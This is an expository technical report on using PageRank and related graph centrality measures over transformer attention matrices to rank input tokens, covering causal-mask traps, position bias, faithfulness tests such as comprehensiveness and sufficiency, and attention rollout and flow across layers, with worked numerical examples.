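# Ranking input tokens by graph centrality on transformer attention

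## Attention, graph centrality and what it means to rely on a token

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At many points in its computation, it gives each token a set of weights over the tokens around it. These attention weights determine how much of one token's content goes into the representation of another. Each weight links two tokens, so together the weights form a network, or graph. Centrality measures score the nodes of a graph by importance. One of the best known is PageRank, which Google created to rank web pages. When applied to attention weights instead of web links, it ranks the input tokens.

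People mainly use such an order to explain a model's output, by taking the top tokens as the part of the input that produced it, or to save computation, by dropping the bottom tokens. *Match-Ignition* (2021), an early example of the second use, describes a system for comparing long texts that runs PageRank inside the attention blocks of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The system discards low-scoring words, so the sequence gets shorter from layer to layer, but it always keeps the special markers that BERT adds to its input. Both uses assume that the output depends on the high-ranked tokens, but the definition of PageRank doesn't guarantee this.

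### How to read an attention matrix

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel on the same tokens.

Within one head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, because large scores make training difficult. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are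 positive and sum to 1. Two tokens with scores of 3 and 0, for instance, get weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. The head's result for token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The attention matrix A is the softmax part of this formula, without V. Its entry (i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, so row i contains the weights token i gives and column j contains the weights token j receives. Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) points out that a column's sum reflects the total attention a token receives.

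Which cells a head can fill depends on the kind of model. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, including later ones. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and during training it must not use tokens that come after the one it is predicting. A causal mask therefore restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, while the code in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) uses minus one billion. Both methods make the forbidden weights 0, so the matrix has only zeros above its diagonal.

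Masked cells are the only true zeros in a softmax matrix. Any finite power of e is greater than zero, so an unmasked weight can be tiny but never nothing: a score of −10 next to a score of 0 still leaves a weight of about 0.00005. (A computer with limited precision may round a small enough weight down to zero, but that is an artefact of the arithmetic.)

### From matrix to ranking

In the graph of an attention matrix A, each token is a node, and an arrow from i to j has weight A(i, j). *Zero-TPrune* (2023), which presents a method for pruning tokens in already trained transformers, builds its graph this way and describes each token as voting for other tokens through the attention it pays them. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) builds a larger graph, with a separate node for each token at each layer and arrows from every layer to the one below.

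Even the small graph involves a choice, because the encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads and so produces 48 attention matrices for one input. Many researchers average over the heads. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, consider this reasonable if the heads behave alike, but warn that uninformative heads may dilute the signal. *Zero-TPrune* reports that a plain average of the heads' scores can put tokens in the wrong order.

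The simplest score on this graph is a token's incoming attention, which is the sum of its column. In a decoder, the first token can receive attention from every token in the sequence, while the last can receive it only from itself, so *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling* (2025) divides each column sum by the number of tokens able to attend to that token. Both versions give attention from every token equal weight, regardless of how much attention that token itself receives.

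Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to attention from high-scoring tokens. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the tokens that attend to it, each multiplied by the attention it gives. If π is the row vector of scores, then π = πA, so π is a left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 1. The scores can also be understood through a random walk between tokens. Each row of A sums to 1, so the attention weights can serve as the probabilities of moving from one token to the next. If the walk settles down, π gives the share of time it spends on each token. Erel and colleagues, who work with image models, call this long-run distribution TokenRank.

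The walk does not always settle down. A graph may contain separate regions that the walker cannot leave, in which case the result depends on the starting point, or it may send the walker round a loop of fixed length for ever. PageRank removes both problems with random restarts. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compared the method to an idealized web surfer. At each step the surfer follows a link with probability α, the damping factor, and with probability 1 − α jumps to a page drawn from a restart distribution u. In symbols,

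π = (1 − α)u + απP,

where P holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another. For an attention graph, P is simply the attention matrix. The usual damping factor is 0.85, which is also the value in *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026), a recent paper that uses PageRank to score the nodes of ordinary graphs.

Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, sets out why the equation is so convenient. For any α between 0 and 1 it has exactly one solution. To find it, start from u and apply the right-hand side again and again; each round shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of α. At 0.85, fifty rounds bring the total error below 0.001. (Gleich writes the matrix with rows and columns exchanged, so his version of the equation has the vector on the other side.)

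Gleich also distinguishes two uses of PageRank by where the walk restarts. If u is uniform, the walk is equally likely to restart at any node, and PageRank measures importance in the graph as a whole. If u favours certain nodes, the walk keeps returning to their neighbourhood, so the result, called personalized PageRank, measures importance relative to those nodes. On an attention graph, one could restart the walk at the token from which the prediction is read, to measure how important other tokens are relative to it.

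### A four-token example

Counting votes and weighting them can produce different rankings. Suppose token a attends to b with weight 0.9 and to c with weight 0.1, b and c attend only to a, and d attends only to c. This graph must come from an encoder, because a and b attend to each other.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from a | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attention from b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
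| Attention from c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming attention | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| PageRank (α = 0.85, uniform restarts) | 0.463 | 0.391 | 0.109 | 0.038 |

Token a ranks first by both incoming attention and PageRank. Token c ranks second by incoming attention, but token b ranks second by PageRank, with more than three times the score of c.

The difference comes from d. Most of the attention c receives comes from d, which attends only to c. But no token attends to d, so the walker reaches it only by restarting, and its score is just its share of the restarts, 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. It therefore adds only 0.85 × 0.0375, or about 0.032, to the score of c. Token a gives b slightly less attention, nine tenths of its total, but adds 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.463, or about 0.354, to the score of b because its own score, 0.463, is much higher than d's.

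The walk also shows how the two measures are related. If a quarter of the walkers start on each token and all take one step without restarts, the shares become 0.5, 0.225, 0.275 and 0, which is incoming attention divided by four. After a second step they are 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 and 0, and b ranks above c. Erel and colleagues observe more generally that a column sum is a single step from a uniform start, so it captures only direct attention. In their five-token example, the column sums favour a token that many others attend to. That token passes most of its attention to a second token, which passes it on to a third, and the third ranks highest in the long-run distribution.

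Without restarts, the walk also cycles. A walker who starts on a returns to a every second step, so the shares never settle. Restarts break this cycle, but where they go affects the scores. If every restart goes to d, the score of d rises from 0.038 to 0.150 and that of c from 0.109 to 0.161, even though the attention weights haven't changed.

The zeros in the table keep the arithmetic short. A real encoder would put a small positive weight in each of those cells, including the diagonal, where a token attends to itself. If those weights are small enough, the scores shift a little and the order stays the same. But a long text has many small weights, and they can add up.

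### What it means for a model to rely on a token

All of this describes how attention circulates, whereas reliance is counterfactual. It is how much the model's output would change if part of the input were absent or different. The definition requires a specific output, such as the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen label or that a text generator gives to a particular answer.

Abnar and Zuidema use a model that receives a sentence up to its verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular, because the subject is "key", not "cabinets". In another of their examples, changing the subject from "article" to "articles" flips the model's prediction, which is direct evidence that the model relies on that word. To measure reliance word by word, they replace each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word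 and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Removing or masking part of the input to observe the effect is called ablation.

A reader's view of which words matter in a sentence is evidence about the sentence, but the model may work differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. A ranking of tokens is faithful to the extent that it matches how much the model relies on each token.

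Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some inputs, and it is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

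### Two removal tests

A ranking of tokens implies that the output should depend more on the tokens at the top than on those at the bottom, and an ablation can test this. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, measures this dependence with two numbers. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the set of top-ranked tokens.

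- Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r). It measures how far the probability falls when the top tokens are gone. A high value means that they influenced the prediction.
- Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone). It measures how far the probability falls when only the top tokens remain. A low value means that they are enough to support the prediction.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is favourable. Its confidence drops to 40% without the ten top-ranked words and is 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency 0.05, so the ranking does well on both tests. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Since the result depends on how many tokens are selected, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to 50%, and compare every ranking with a random one.

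Their results show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They scored tokens by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a token's vector) and by LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the outcomes. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but on all seven it was less comprehensive than either alternative. For film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and LIME 0.280, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention. This attention came from a single layer on top of a recurrent network, not from the heads inside a transformer, so the result is a reason to doubt attention graphs but doesn't establish that they are unfaithful. *Evaluating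 and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the annotators' passages do not necessarily score well on the two tests either.

One weakness of the tests is that they treat the input as a collection of separable parts. If a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", deleting either word may change nothing while deleting both changes the prediction. Ablating single words would show no reliance on either, and a ranking that put only "superb" near the top could look sufficient without being comprehensive. Different tests can also rank explanations differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls agreement among such measures questionable and cites a case in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip the model's decision could have the worst sufficiency.

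### The gap between rank and reliance

PageRank uses only the attention matrix. But an attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) therefore supplements TokenRank with a second score, which multiplies the attention a token receives by the squared length of its value vector. This score still covers only one head. The layer then combines its heads, adds back its input vectors and passes each result through a small network, and more layers follow before the output.

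Attention alone cannot determine which tokens a classifier relies on. Suppose two classifiers are trained on the vector that a frozen, trained encoder produces for a review. One predicts whether the review is favourable, and the other whether it concerns a book or a film. The attention matrices are identical for both, and so is every ranking computed from them. But "dreadful" should matter mainly to the first classifier and "paperback" mainly to the second, so no single ranking can be right for both. Personalized restarts do not help, because both classifiers take the same vector as input.

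Still, there is good reason to expect some connection between a token's centrality and the model's reliance on it. Attention is the only way information moves between positions in a transformer, since every other step treats each position separately. If no other position attended to a token in any layer, that token could not affect a prediction made elsewhere in the sequence. But one attention matrix covers only one head in one layer, so a token that ranks low there may still affect the output through other heads or layers. A high rank can also be misleading, because some tokens, often the first, draw heavy attention whatever their content. The central question is when a high rank shows that the output depends on a token, and when it only reflects the token's position, how the graph was built, or attention that carries little information.

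## What PageRank computes on a single attention matrix

The PageRank equation defines each token's score in terms of the scores of other tokens. Substituting the equation into itself again and again removes the circularity and leaves a sum:

π = (1 − α)(u + αuA + α²uA² + α³uA³ + …) = (1 − α) Σ αⁿuAⁿ.

The vector uAⁿ gives the distribution of walkers that start from the restart distribution u and take exactly n steps. Its entry for token j sums the weights of all n-arrow paths ending at j, where a path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it. The factor (1 − α)αⁿ is the probability that a walker takes exactly n steps between one restart and the next. At α = 0.85, the probability is 15% for no steps, about 13% for one step and 72% for two or more. The mean is α/(1 − α), or about 5.7 steps.

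With uniform restarts, the one-step term is incoming attention divided by the number of tokens, and it makes up only about an eighth of the total. The damping factor α sets the weight of longer paths. As α approaches 0, *PureRank* (2025) notes, all scores approach the same value. The small differences that remain come almost entirely from the one-step term, so for a small enough α, tokens rank by incoming attention, apart from ties. As α approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of the undamped walk, if that walk converges.

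At intermediate values of α, tokens can change rank. In the earlier four-token example, c receives more attention than b, but b has the higher PageRank. Solving the equations for general α shows that b overtakes c once α exceeds 1/9 (own calculation). *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) finds that such switches can radically alter rankings in directed networks. Nothing about attention favors α = 0.85, which many PageRank users keep out of habit.

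### Can one layer's attention take several hops?

Information in a transformer never travels along most of these paths. Within a layer, every head reads the token vectors that entered the layer. If a attends to b and b attends to c, the head mixes some of b into a and some of c into b at the same time, so a receives b as it was before c's contribution was added. Information from c can reach a through b only in a later layer, which computes a new attention matrix from the updated vectors. A² therefore describes two-step paths that information does not take in the forward pass, the computation from input to output.

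Erel and colleagues concede that attention acts only directly within a layer, but argue that the indirect paths still summarise how a head organises its tokens. In the image models they study, tokens from similar regions attend to one another and form clusters. The random walk tends to stay within these clusters, while stray weights scatter it, so a few steps bring out the clusters and reduce the noise. Erel and colleagues illustrate this with the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix, which is larger when the starting token influences the walk for longer. For one head, it was 0.44 on a real image and 0.16 on random pixels.

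This is a reasonable defence of PageRank as a description of a head, but it doesn't show that information travelled along a five-hop path. That limitation would matter less if neighbouring layers had nearly the same attention matrix, because powers of one matrix would then approximate the product of several. The architecture doesn't guarantee that similarity, and multiplying the actual matrices avoids having to assume it.

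### The causal mask traps the walker

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the attention matrix is a 1 followed by zeros. A random walker who reaches it stays there until the next restart. Every later token gives the first some positive weight, because the softmax cannot produce a true zero, so a walker on any later token has some chance of moving to the first at each step. Without restarts, all walkers end up on the first token, so undamped PageRank on a decoder's attention matrix gives that token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0, whatever the input.

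*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for stacked layers with different matrices. If the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds, cumulative attention converges on the first token exponentially fast as layers are added, regardless of content. A sliding window, which lets each token see only a fixed number of predecessors, slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. A prefix mask makes the first K tokens visible to all the others, so attention converges on those K tokens together. The walk on a single matrix behaves the same way, except that inside a prefix the attention weights still determine how the walker divides its time.

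Restarts rescue the other tokens from a score of zero. Since a token receives attention only from itself and later tokens, one can solve for the scores exactly by starting at the last token and working backwards:

πⱼ = [(1 − α)uⱼ + α Σ πᵢA(i, j)] / (1 − αA(j, j)), where the sum runs over all i > j.

For the first token, A(1, 1) = 1, so the denominator is 1 − α. At α = 0.85, dividing by it multiplies everything that arrives at this trap by 6.7. The factor is smaller for other tokens, at 3.1 for one that gives itself 80% of its attention and 1.09 for one that gives itself 10%. A token's high rank can therefore come partly from its attention to itself.

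To isolate the effect of position, we assume that a head ignores content and every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses the resulting attention matrix to model a decoder before training, when queries and keys are random and so have no systematic relation. With four tokens, the matrix's rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The table compares several scores on this matrix, all calculated for this report with α = 0.85 and uniform restarts unless otherwise noted in the row.

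| Score under uniform causal attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming attention, divided by 4 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| PageRank | 0.770 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| PageRank without damping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PageRank, all restarts at token 4 | 0.655 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.190 |
| PageRank, edges reversed | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.722 |
| PageRank, co-attention graph | 0.458 | 0.271 | 0.171 | 0.099 |

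Both incoming attention and PageRank rank the tokens by position, because nothing else distinguishes them. PageRank enlarges the effect, with the first token scoring nearly seven times as high as the second, compared with about twice as high by incoming attention. Restarting only at the last token, where a decoder's next prediction is read, does little to correct this. The restarts raise the last token's score, but the first token still has almost two thirds of the total.

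The gap between PageRank and incoming attention grows with the length of the text. Under uniform attention, each token's PageRank follows from its predecessor's by πⱼ₊₁ = (1 − α/j)πⱼ (own derivation). In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token has 33% of all PageRank but only 0.75% of all incoming attention. The first ten tokens together have half of the PageRank and less than 6% of the incoming attention.

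Further into the text, the scores fall off roughly as j^(−α). Chowdhury's formulas lead to the same curve. For a long text, Chowdhury derives (ln 1/x)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! as the probability density at relative position x after exactly n steps of a walk from the last token. Summing these terms with weights (1 − α)αⁿ gives α(1 − α)x^(−α), and the remaining share of 1 − α is on the last token.

Web graphs also have traps, but milder ones. *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor* reports that at a damping factor of 0.85, groups of pages that a surfer could not leave held 1.95 and 3.44 times their fair share of PageRank in two datasets. At the same value, the first of 1,000 tokens under uniform attention holds 331 times its fair share. According to *Distribution of PageRank Mass Among Principle Components of the Web* (2007), the parts of the web outside such traps keep a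 high share even at very large damping factors and lose it only as the factor tends to 1. In the 1,000-token case, the trap gains a large share at much lower values: the first token holds 3% at α = 0.5, 33% at 0.85 and 69% at 0.95. A value of α that is harmless on the web may therefore be too high here.

In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Kim and Park (2026) use PageRank to choose which tokens a running model keeps in memory. Varying α between 0.75 and 0.95 changed their average benchmark scores by less than half a point. But they stop the walk after three steps, which limits how many walkers can accumulate at the first token.

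### When position outweighs content

Position matters most when it conflicts with content. Suppose a head attends strongly to token 3. Token 2 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to tokens 1 and 2; token 3 gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to tokens 1 to 3; and token 4 gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05 to tokens 1 to 4. These figures are also this report's own calculations.

| Score with strong attention to token 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
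|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming attention | 1.45 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| PageRank | 0.615 | 0.140 | 0.206 | 0.039 |
| PageRank without weights below 0.15 | 0.407 | 0.093 | 0.463 | 0.038 |
| PageRank, divided by its value under uniform attention | 0.80 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 0.82 |

Token 3 receives the most attention, but PageRank ranks token 1 first, with three times token 3's score. It does so even though only token 1 and its neighbour give token 1 more than a tenth of their attention.

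The advantage of early tokens may not be entirely an artefact, because position also affects the model's behaviour. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final output vector of a 24-layer language model responds to a small change at each input position. Both before and after training, the response was large at the start of the text, weak in the middle and largest at the very end. But PageRank on one causal matrix reproduces only half of this pattern. In the uniform case it ranks the last token lowest, but in the network the last token has a direct route to the output because each layer adds its input back to its result.

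### Which way the arrows point

So far the walker has moved from each token to the tokens it attends to. If the arrows are reversed and their weights rescaled so that each token's outgoing probabilities again sum to 1, the walker moves from each token to the tokens that attend to it. Erel and colleagues use this version to find hubs, the tokens from which attention flows out.

Under a causal mask, reversing the arrows moves the trap from the first token to the last. The last token receives attention only from itself, so without restarts a walker that reaches it stays there forever. With restarts, the last of the four tokens under uniform attention scores 0.722 and the first 0.063. This order is the opposite of the forward one, though the attention weights are the same. An account of a PageRank ranking that omits the direction of the arrows therefore omits what may explain most of the result.

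Ignoring direction removes both traps, but it also leaves PageRank little different from adding up each token's link weights. In a symmetric graph, the link between two tokens has the same weight both ways. A token's weighted degree is the sum of its link weights. If the number of walkers on each token is proportional to its weighted degree, then the number crossing from i to j in one step is proportional to the weight of their link, and so is the number crossing back. The two flows cancel, so the number of walkers on each token stays the same. The undamped walk therefore ranks tokens by weighted degree, a result that *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (2008) states for undirected graphs in general.

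The simplest way to make an attention matrix symmetric is to average it with its transpose, so the link between tokens i and j has weight (A(i, j) + A(j, i))/2. Each row of A sums to 1, so the weighted degree of token j is half the sum of 1 and its incoming attention, which is the sum of column j in A. The undamped ranking is therefore the same as ranking tokens by incoming attention (own derivation).

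With restarts, this equality holds exactly only if the restart distribution also matches degree, as *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (Grolmusz, 2012) proves. The paper also bounds the distance between PageRank and the degree distribution, measured as the sum of absolute differences. PageRank is at most as far from the degree distribution as the restart distribution is, and at least (1 − α)/(1 + α) times as far, which is 8% at α = 0.85. *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues, 2015) shows that on large random graphs that are well connected throughout, PageRank approaches a mixture of the restart and degree distributions. With uniform restarts, such a mixture keeps the order by degree and only brings the scores closer together.

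Co-attention graphs are another symmetric construction. They link two tokens if the same tokens attend to both. The matrix is S = AᵀA, so S(i, j) is the sum over all tokens q of A(q, i)A(q, j). A walker on token i moves back to a token that attends to i, then forward to a token that it attends to. Kim and Park use this graph in one version of their method and note that the row sums of S are Aᵀ1, where 1 is a column of ones. This holds when every row of A sums to 1, because then A1 = 1 and S1 = AᵀA1 = Aᵀ1.

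Aᵀ1 is the list of column sums, or incoming attention. Since S is symmetric, its undamped ranking is again the ranking by incoming attention. (This last step is this report's own derivation. Kim and Park use a damped walk with extra restarts at recent tokens, so their scores differ.) With uniform causal attention and α = 0.85, the co-attention graph gives the first token a score of 0.458, which is less than its share of incoming attention and far less than the 0.770 from the directed graph. A co-attention ranking is therefore less exposed to the trap, but it also adds less information beyond incoming attention.

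### Adding each token's link to itself

Because each layer adds its input back to its output, a token keeps much of its own content even if it attends elsewhere. A common way to represent this is to average the attention matrix with the identity matrix I. At each step, the walker stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves as before.

Erel and colleagues point out that this leaves the undamped distribution unchanged, since a walker who often pauses still divides its time between tokens in the same proportions. With restarts the pauses do matter. Put (I + A)/2 in place of A in the PageRank equation and collect the terms in π. The result is the PageRank equation for the original matrix with a new damping factor,

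α′ = α / (2 − α).

Averaging the attention matrix with the identity, to represent the residual connection, gives the same PageRank scores as keeping the original matrix and lowering α to α/(2 − α), which is about 0.74 when α = 0.85 (own derivation). The walker now pauses on half of its steps, so the mean number of steps it takes along the original matrix between restarts falls from 5.7 to 2.8. Under uniform causal attention with four tokens, the first token's score drops from 0.770 to 0.645. A researcher who adds the identity this way is therefore only shortening the walk, and could get the same ranking by lowering α.

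*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) finds a similar pattern for products across layers. A stronger identity component shifts weight towards late tokens, but with any fixed, nonzero share of attention, the weight ends up on the first token if the stack is deep enough.

### Combining heads and cutting weak links

A layer has many heads, so one has to combine either their matrices or their rankings. Averaging the matrices is simple, and the rows of the average still sum to 1. Averaging doesn't weaken the trap at the first token, since that token attends only to itself in every head. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that their results on position hold unchanged for the average.

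Incoming attention scores are the same whether the heads are averaged before or after summing the columns. The order can change PageRank scores because PageRank multiplies weights along paths. If a attends to b in one head and b attends to c in another, the averaged matrix contains a path from a to c that exists in neither head. Ranking each head separately and then averaging the scores excludes such mixed paths, but requires deciding how much each head's ranking should count.

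Taking the largest weight that any head gives to each link favours tokens that one specialised head picks out. Suppose one of eight heads gives token x a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it 0.02, while all eight give token y 0.15. The average is higher for y (0.15 against 0.118), but the maximum is higher for x (0.8 against 0.15). The rows of the maximum matrix usually sum to more than 1, so one has to rescale them before the walk, which shrinks every link from a token on which the heads disagree.

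Erel and colleagues instead weight the heads by the second-largest eigenvalue, because they take a slow walk to indicate structure. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to a decoder, whose attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries. The largest is the first token's 1, and the second-largest is the greatest weight that any later token gives to itself. The method would therefore favour any head in which a single later token attends almost entirely to itself, however noisy the rest of the matrix is (own derivation).

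The other common adjustment is to delete links below some threshold, either to save memory or to remove the many tiny weights that a softmax produces. This changes the graph more than the size of the weights suggests. Wu and colleagues attribute the pull towards the first token to the softmax never cutting a link completely. They cite experiments in which replacing the softmax with ReLU, which can output exact zeros, made attention sinks less pronounced. The model still uses the links that a threshold removes from the analyst's graph.

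In the example with strong attention to token 3, deleting all weights below 0.15 and rescaling the rows leaves token 3 attending only to itself, which makes it a second trap. Its score rises from 0.206 to 0.463, while the first token's falls from 0.615 to 0.407. Here the cut happens to favour the token with the most incoming attention, but the same cut would turn any token with strong self-attention into a trap.

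Fixed thresholds also treat long texts differently from short ones. A token at position 200 that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would delete its entire row and leave it without outgoing links. Gleich calls such nodes dangling nodes and stresses that one must decide where a walker goes from them. Commonly the walker restarts, and then a token with broad attention adds to the weight of the restart distribution.

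### Correcting for position

The easiest correction is to leave the first token out of the ranking. In a causal matrix its score feeds into no other token's score, so the rest keep their order and ratios. Treating the first token as a dangling node, so that the walker restarts on leaving it, also preserves those ratios, and it keeps the first token in the ranking without letting it trap the walker. Under uniform attention with four tokens, the scores become 0.335, 0.335, 0.193 and 0.138 (own calculation). Scores still fall from early to late tokens, because more tokens can attend to the early ones.

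Dividing each score by the score the same position would have under uniform causal attention removes the slope. In the example with strong attention to token 3, this moves token 3 to the top with a quotient of 3.09, and the first token falls from first place to last. However, the division favors late positions. Token 4 gets only 0.05 of attention, all from itself, yet its quotient of 0.82 is higher than the first token's. Restarts alone guarantee it a score of 0.0375, and the uniform baseline for the last position is 0.0476, so its quotient can't fall below 0.79. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the last token's quotient can't fall below 0.999 even if nothing attends to it, while the quotient of an ignored second token can fall to 0.003.

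Subtracting the guaranteed restart share before dividing removes this floor but creates the opposite problem. The baseline for the last of 1,000 tokens is then close to zero, so if that token's attention weight on itself is 0.3, its quotient is about 400 (own calculation). A safer baseline might be the same head's average PageRank at each position over many unrelated texts, which would also capture any learned preference for recent tokens or the first token. Chowdhury cites a similar approach by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who subtracted the purely positional part of a model's attention and found that the model then made better use of information in the middle of long texts.

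*Compactor* (Chari and Van Durme, 2025) removes the mask instead. It computes the softmax over all pairs of tokens and uses the column sums as one part of a score for deciding which tokens to keep in memory. The full matrix is impractical to compute, so it processes the text in blocks. Without the mask, the first token has no special place in the graph and would not automatically trap a walk. But the model never uses the weights above the diagonal, so a ranking based on them partly reflects matches between queries and keys that had no effect on the output.

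## Following attention across layers: rollout, maximum flow and Shapley values

In the first layer of a transformer, each position holds only its own token. That layer adds content from other tokens, so from the second layer on each position holds a mixture. If a position in layer 5 gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "key", it may be picking up information about "key", the words next to it or the whole sentence. A late attention matrix therefore shows which positions a head reads, but not which input tokens the content came from.

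Abnar and Zuidema saw the effect in a six-layer model, whose attention weights differed between positions in the first few layers but were almost uniform above the third. To trace content back to the input, they built a layered graph with one node for each input token and one for each position after every layer, giving n(L + 1) nodes for n tokens and L layers. Each link connects a position to one in the layer below and is weighted by the attention between them, averaged over heads. To represent the residual connection, they replaced each attention matrix A with Â = (A + I)/2, so half of each position's weight goes directly to the same position in the layer below.

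### Two ways to score the paths

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of content that passes along a link. It multiplies the weights along a path and adds up all the paths between two nodes, which amounts to multiplying the matrices:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁.

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to position i at the top.

Attention flow treats the attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, and paths that share a link must share its capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow between that token and the chosen position in the top layer.

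Suppose a two-layer encoder reads three tokens, r, a and b, and a classifier takes its input from r's position at the top. In layer 1, r attends only to a, while b gives 0.2 of its attention to a and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, r attends only to b. (The attention that a gives doesn't matter here, because r ignores a's position in layer 2.) After averaging with the identity, r's weights in layer 2 are 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on b. In layer 1, r gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to a, and b gives 0.1 to a and 0.9 to itself. Four paths lead from the top to the input:

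| Path | Product of weights | Narrowest link |
|---|---|---|
| r → r → r | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| r → r → a | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| r → b → a | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 |
| r → b → b | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 |

Paths that end at the same token share no links in this small graph, so they can be added up. The last column of the next table is used later. All figures were calculated for this report.

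| Score | r | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from r in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Flow, one token at a time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Flow to all tokens at once | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Token a gets no weight in layer 2, although r had already collected content from a in layer 1. Rollout and flow both give it a positive score, but rollout ranks b first and flow ranks a first. Rollout reduces a path's score at every link, whereas flow limits it only by the link with the smallest capacity. This raises the flow score of a token that the top position can reach by several routes.

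Flow also takes more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow. A text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation for rollout and 10,000 times as much for flow.

### A walk of fixed length

Rollout is also a random walk. The walker starts at a chosen position at the top, moves down one layer per step and stops at the input after L steps. PageRank on a single matrix has no fixed start or end.

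Rollout and PageRank are easiest to compare when every layer has the same attention matrix A. Rollout is then ((I + A)/2) to the power L, which is a weighted sum of powers of A. The weight of Aⁿ is C(L, n)/2ᴸ, where C(L, n) is the number of ways to choose n layers out of L. With 12 layers, the walker follows attention 6 times on average and almost always between 2 and 10 times. PageRank at α = 0.85 has a similar average, 5.7, but 15% of its walks have no steps and some are very long, so its scores mix direct and remote connections much more than rollout's do. When the layers differ, as they do in a real model, rollout also uses their matrices in the order the model applies them.

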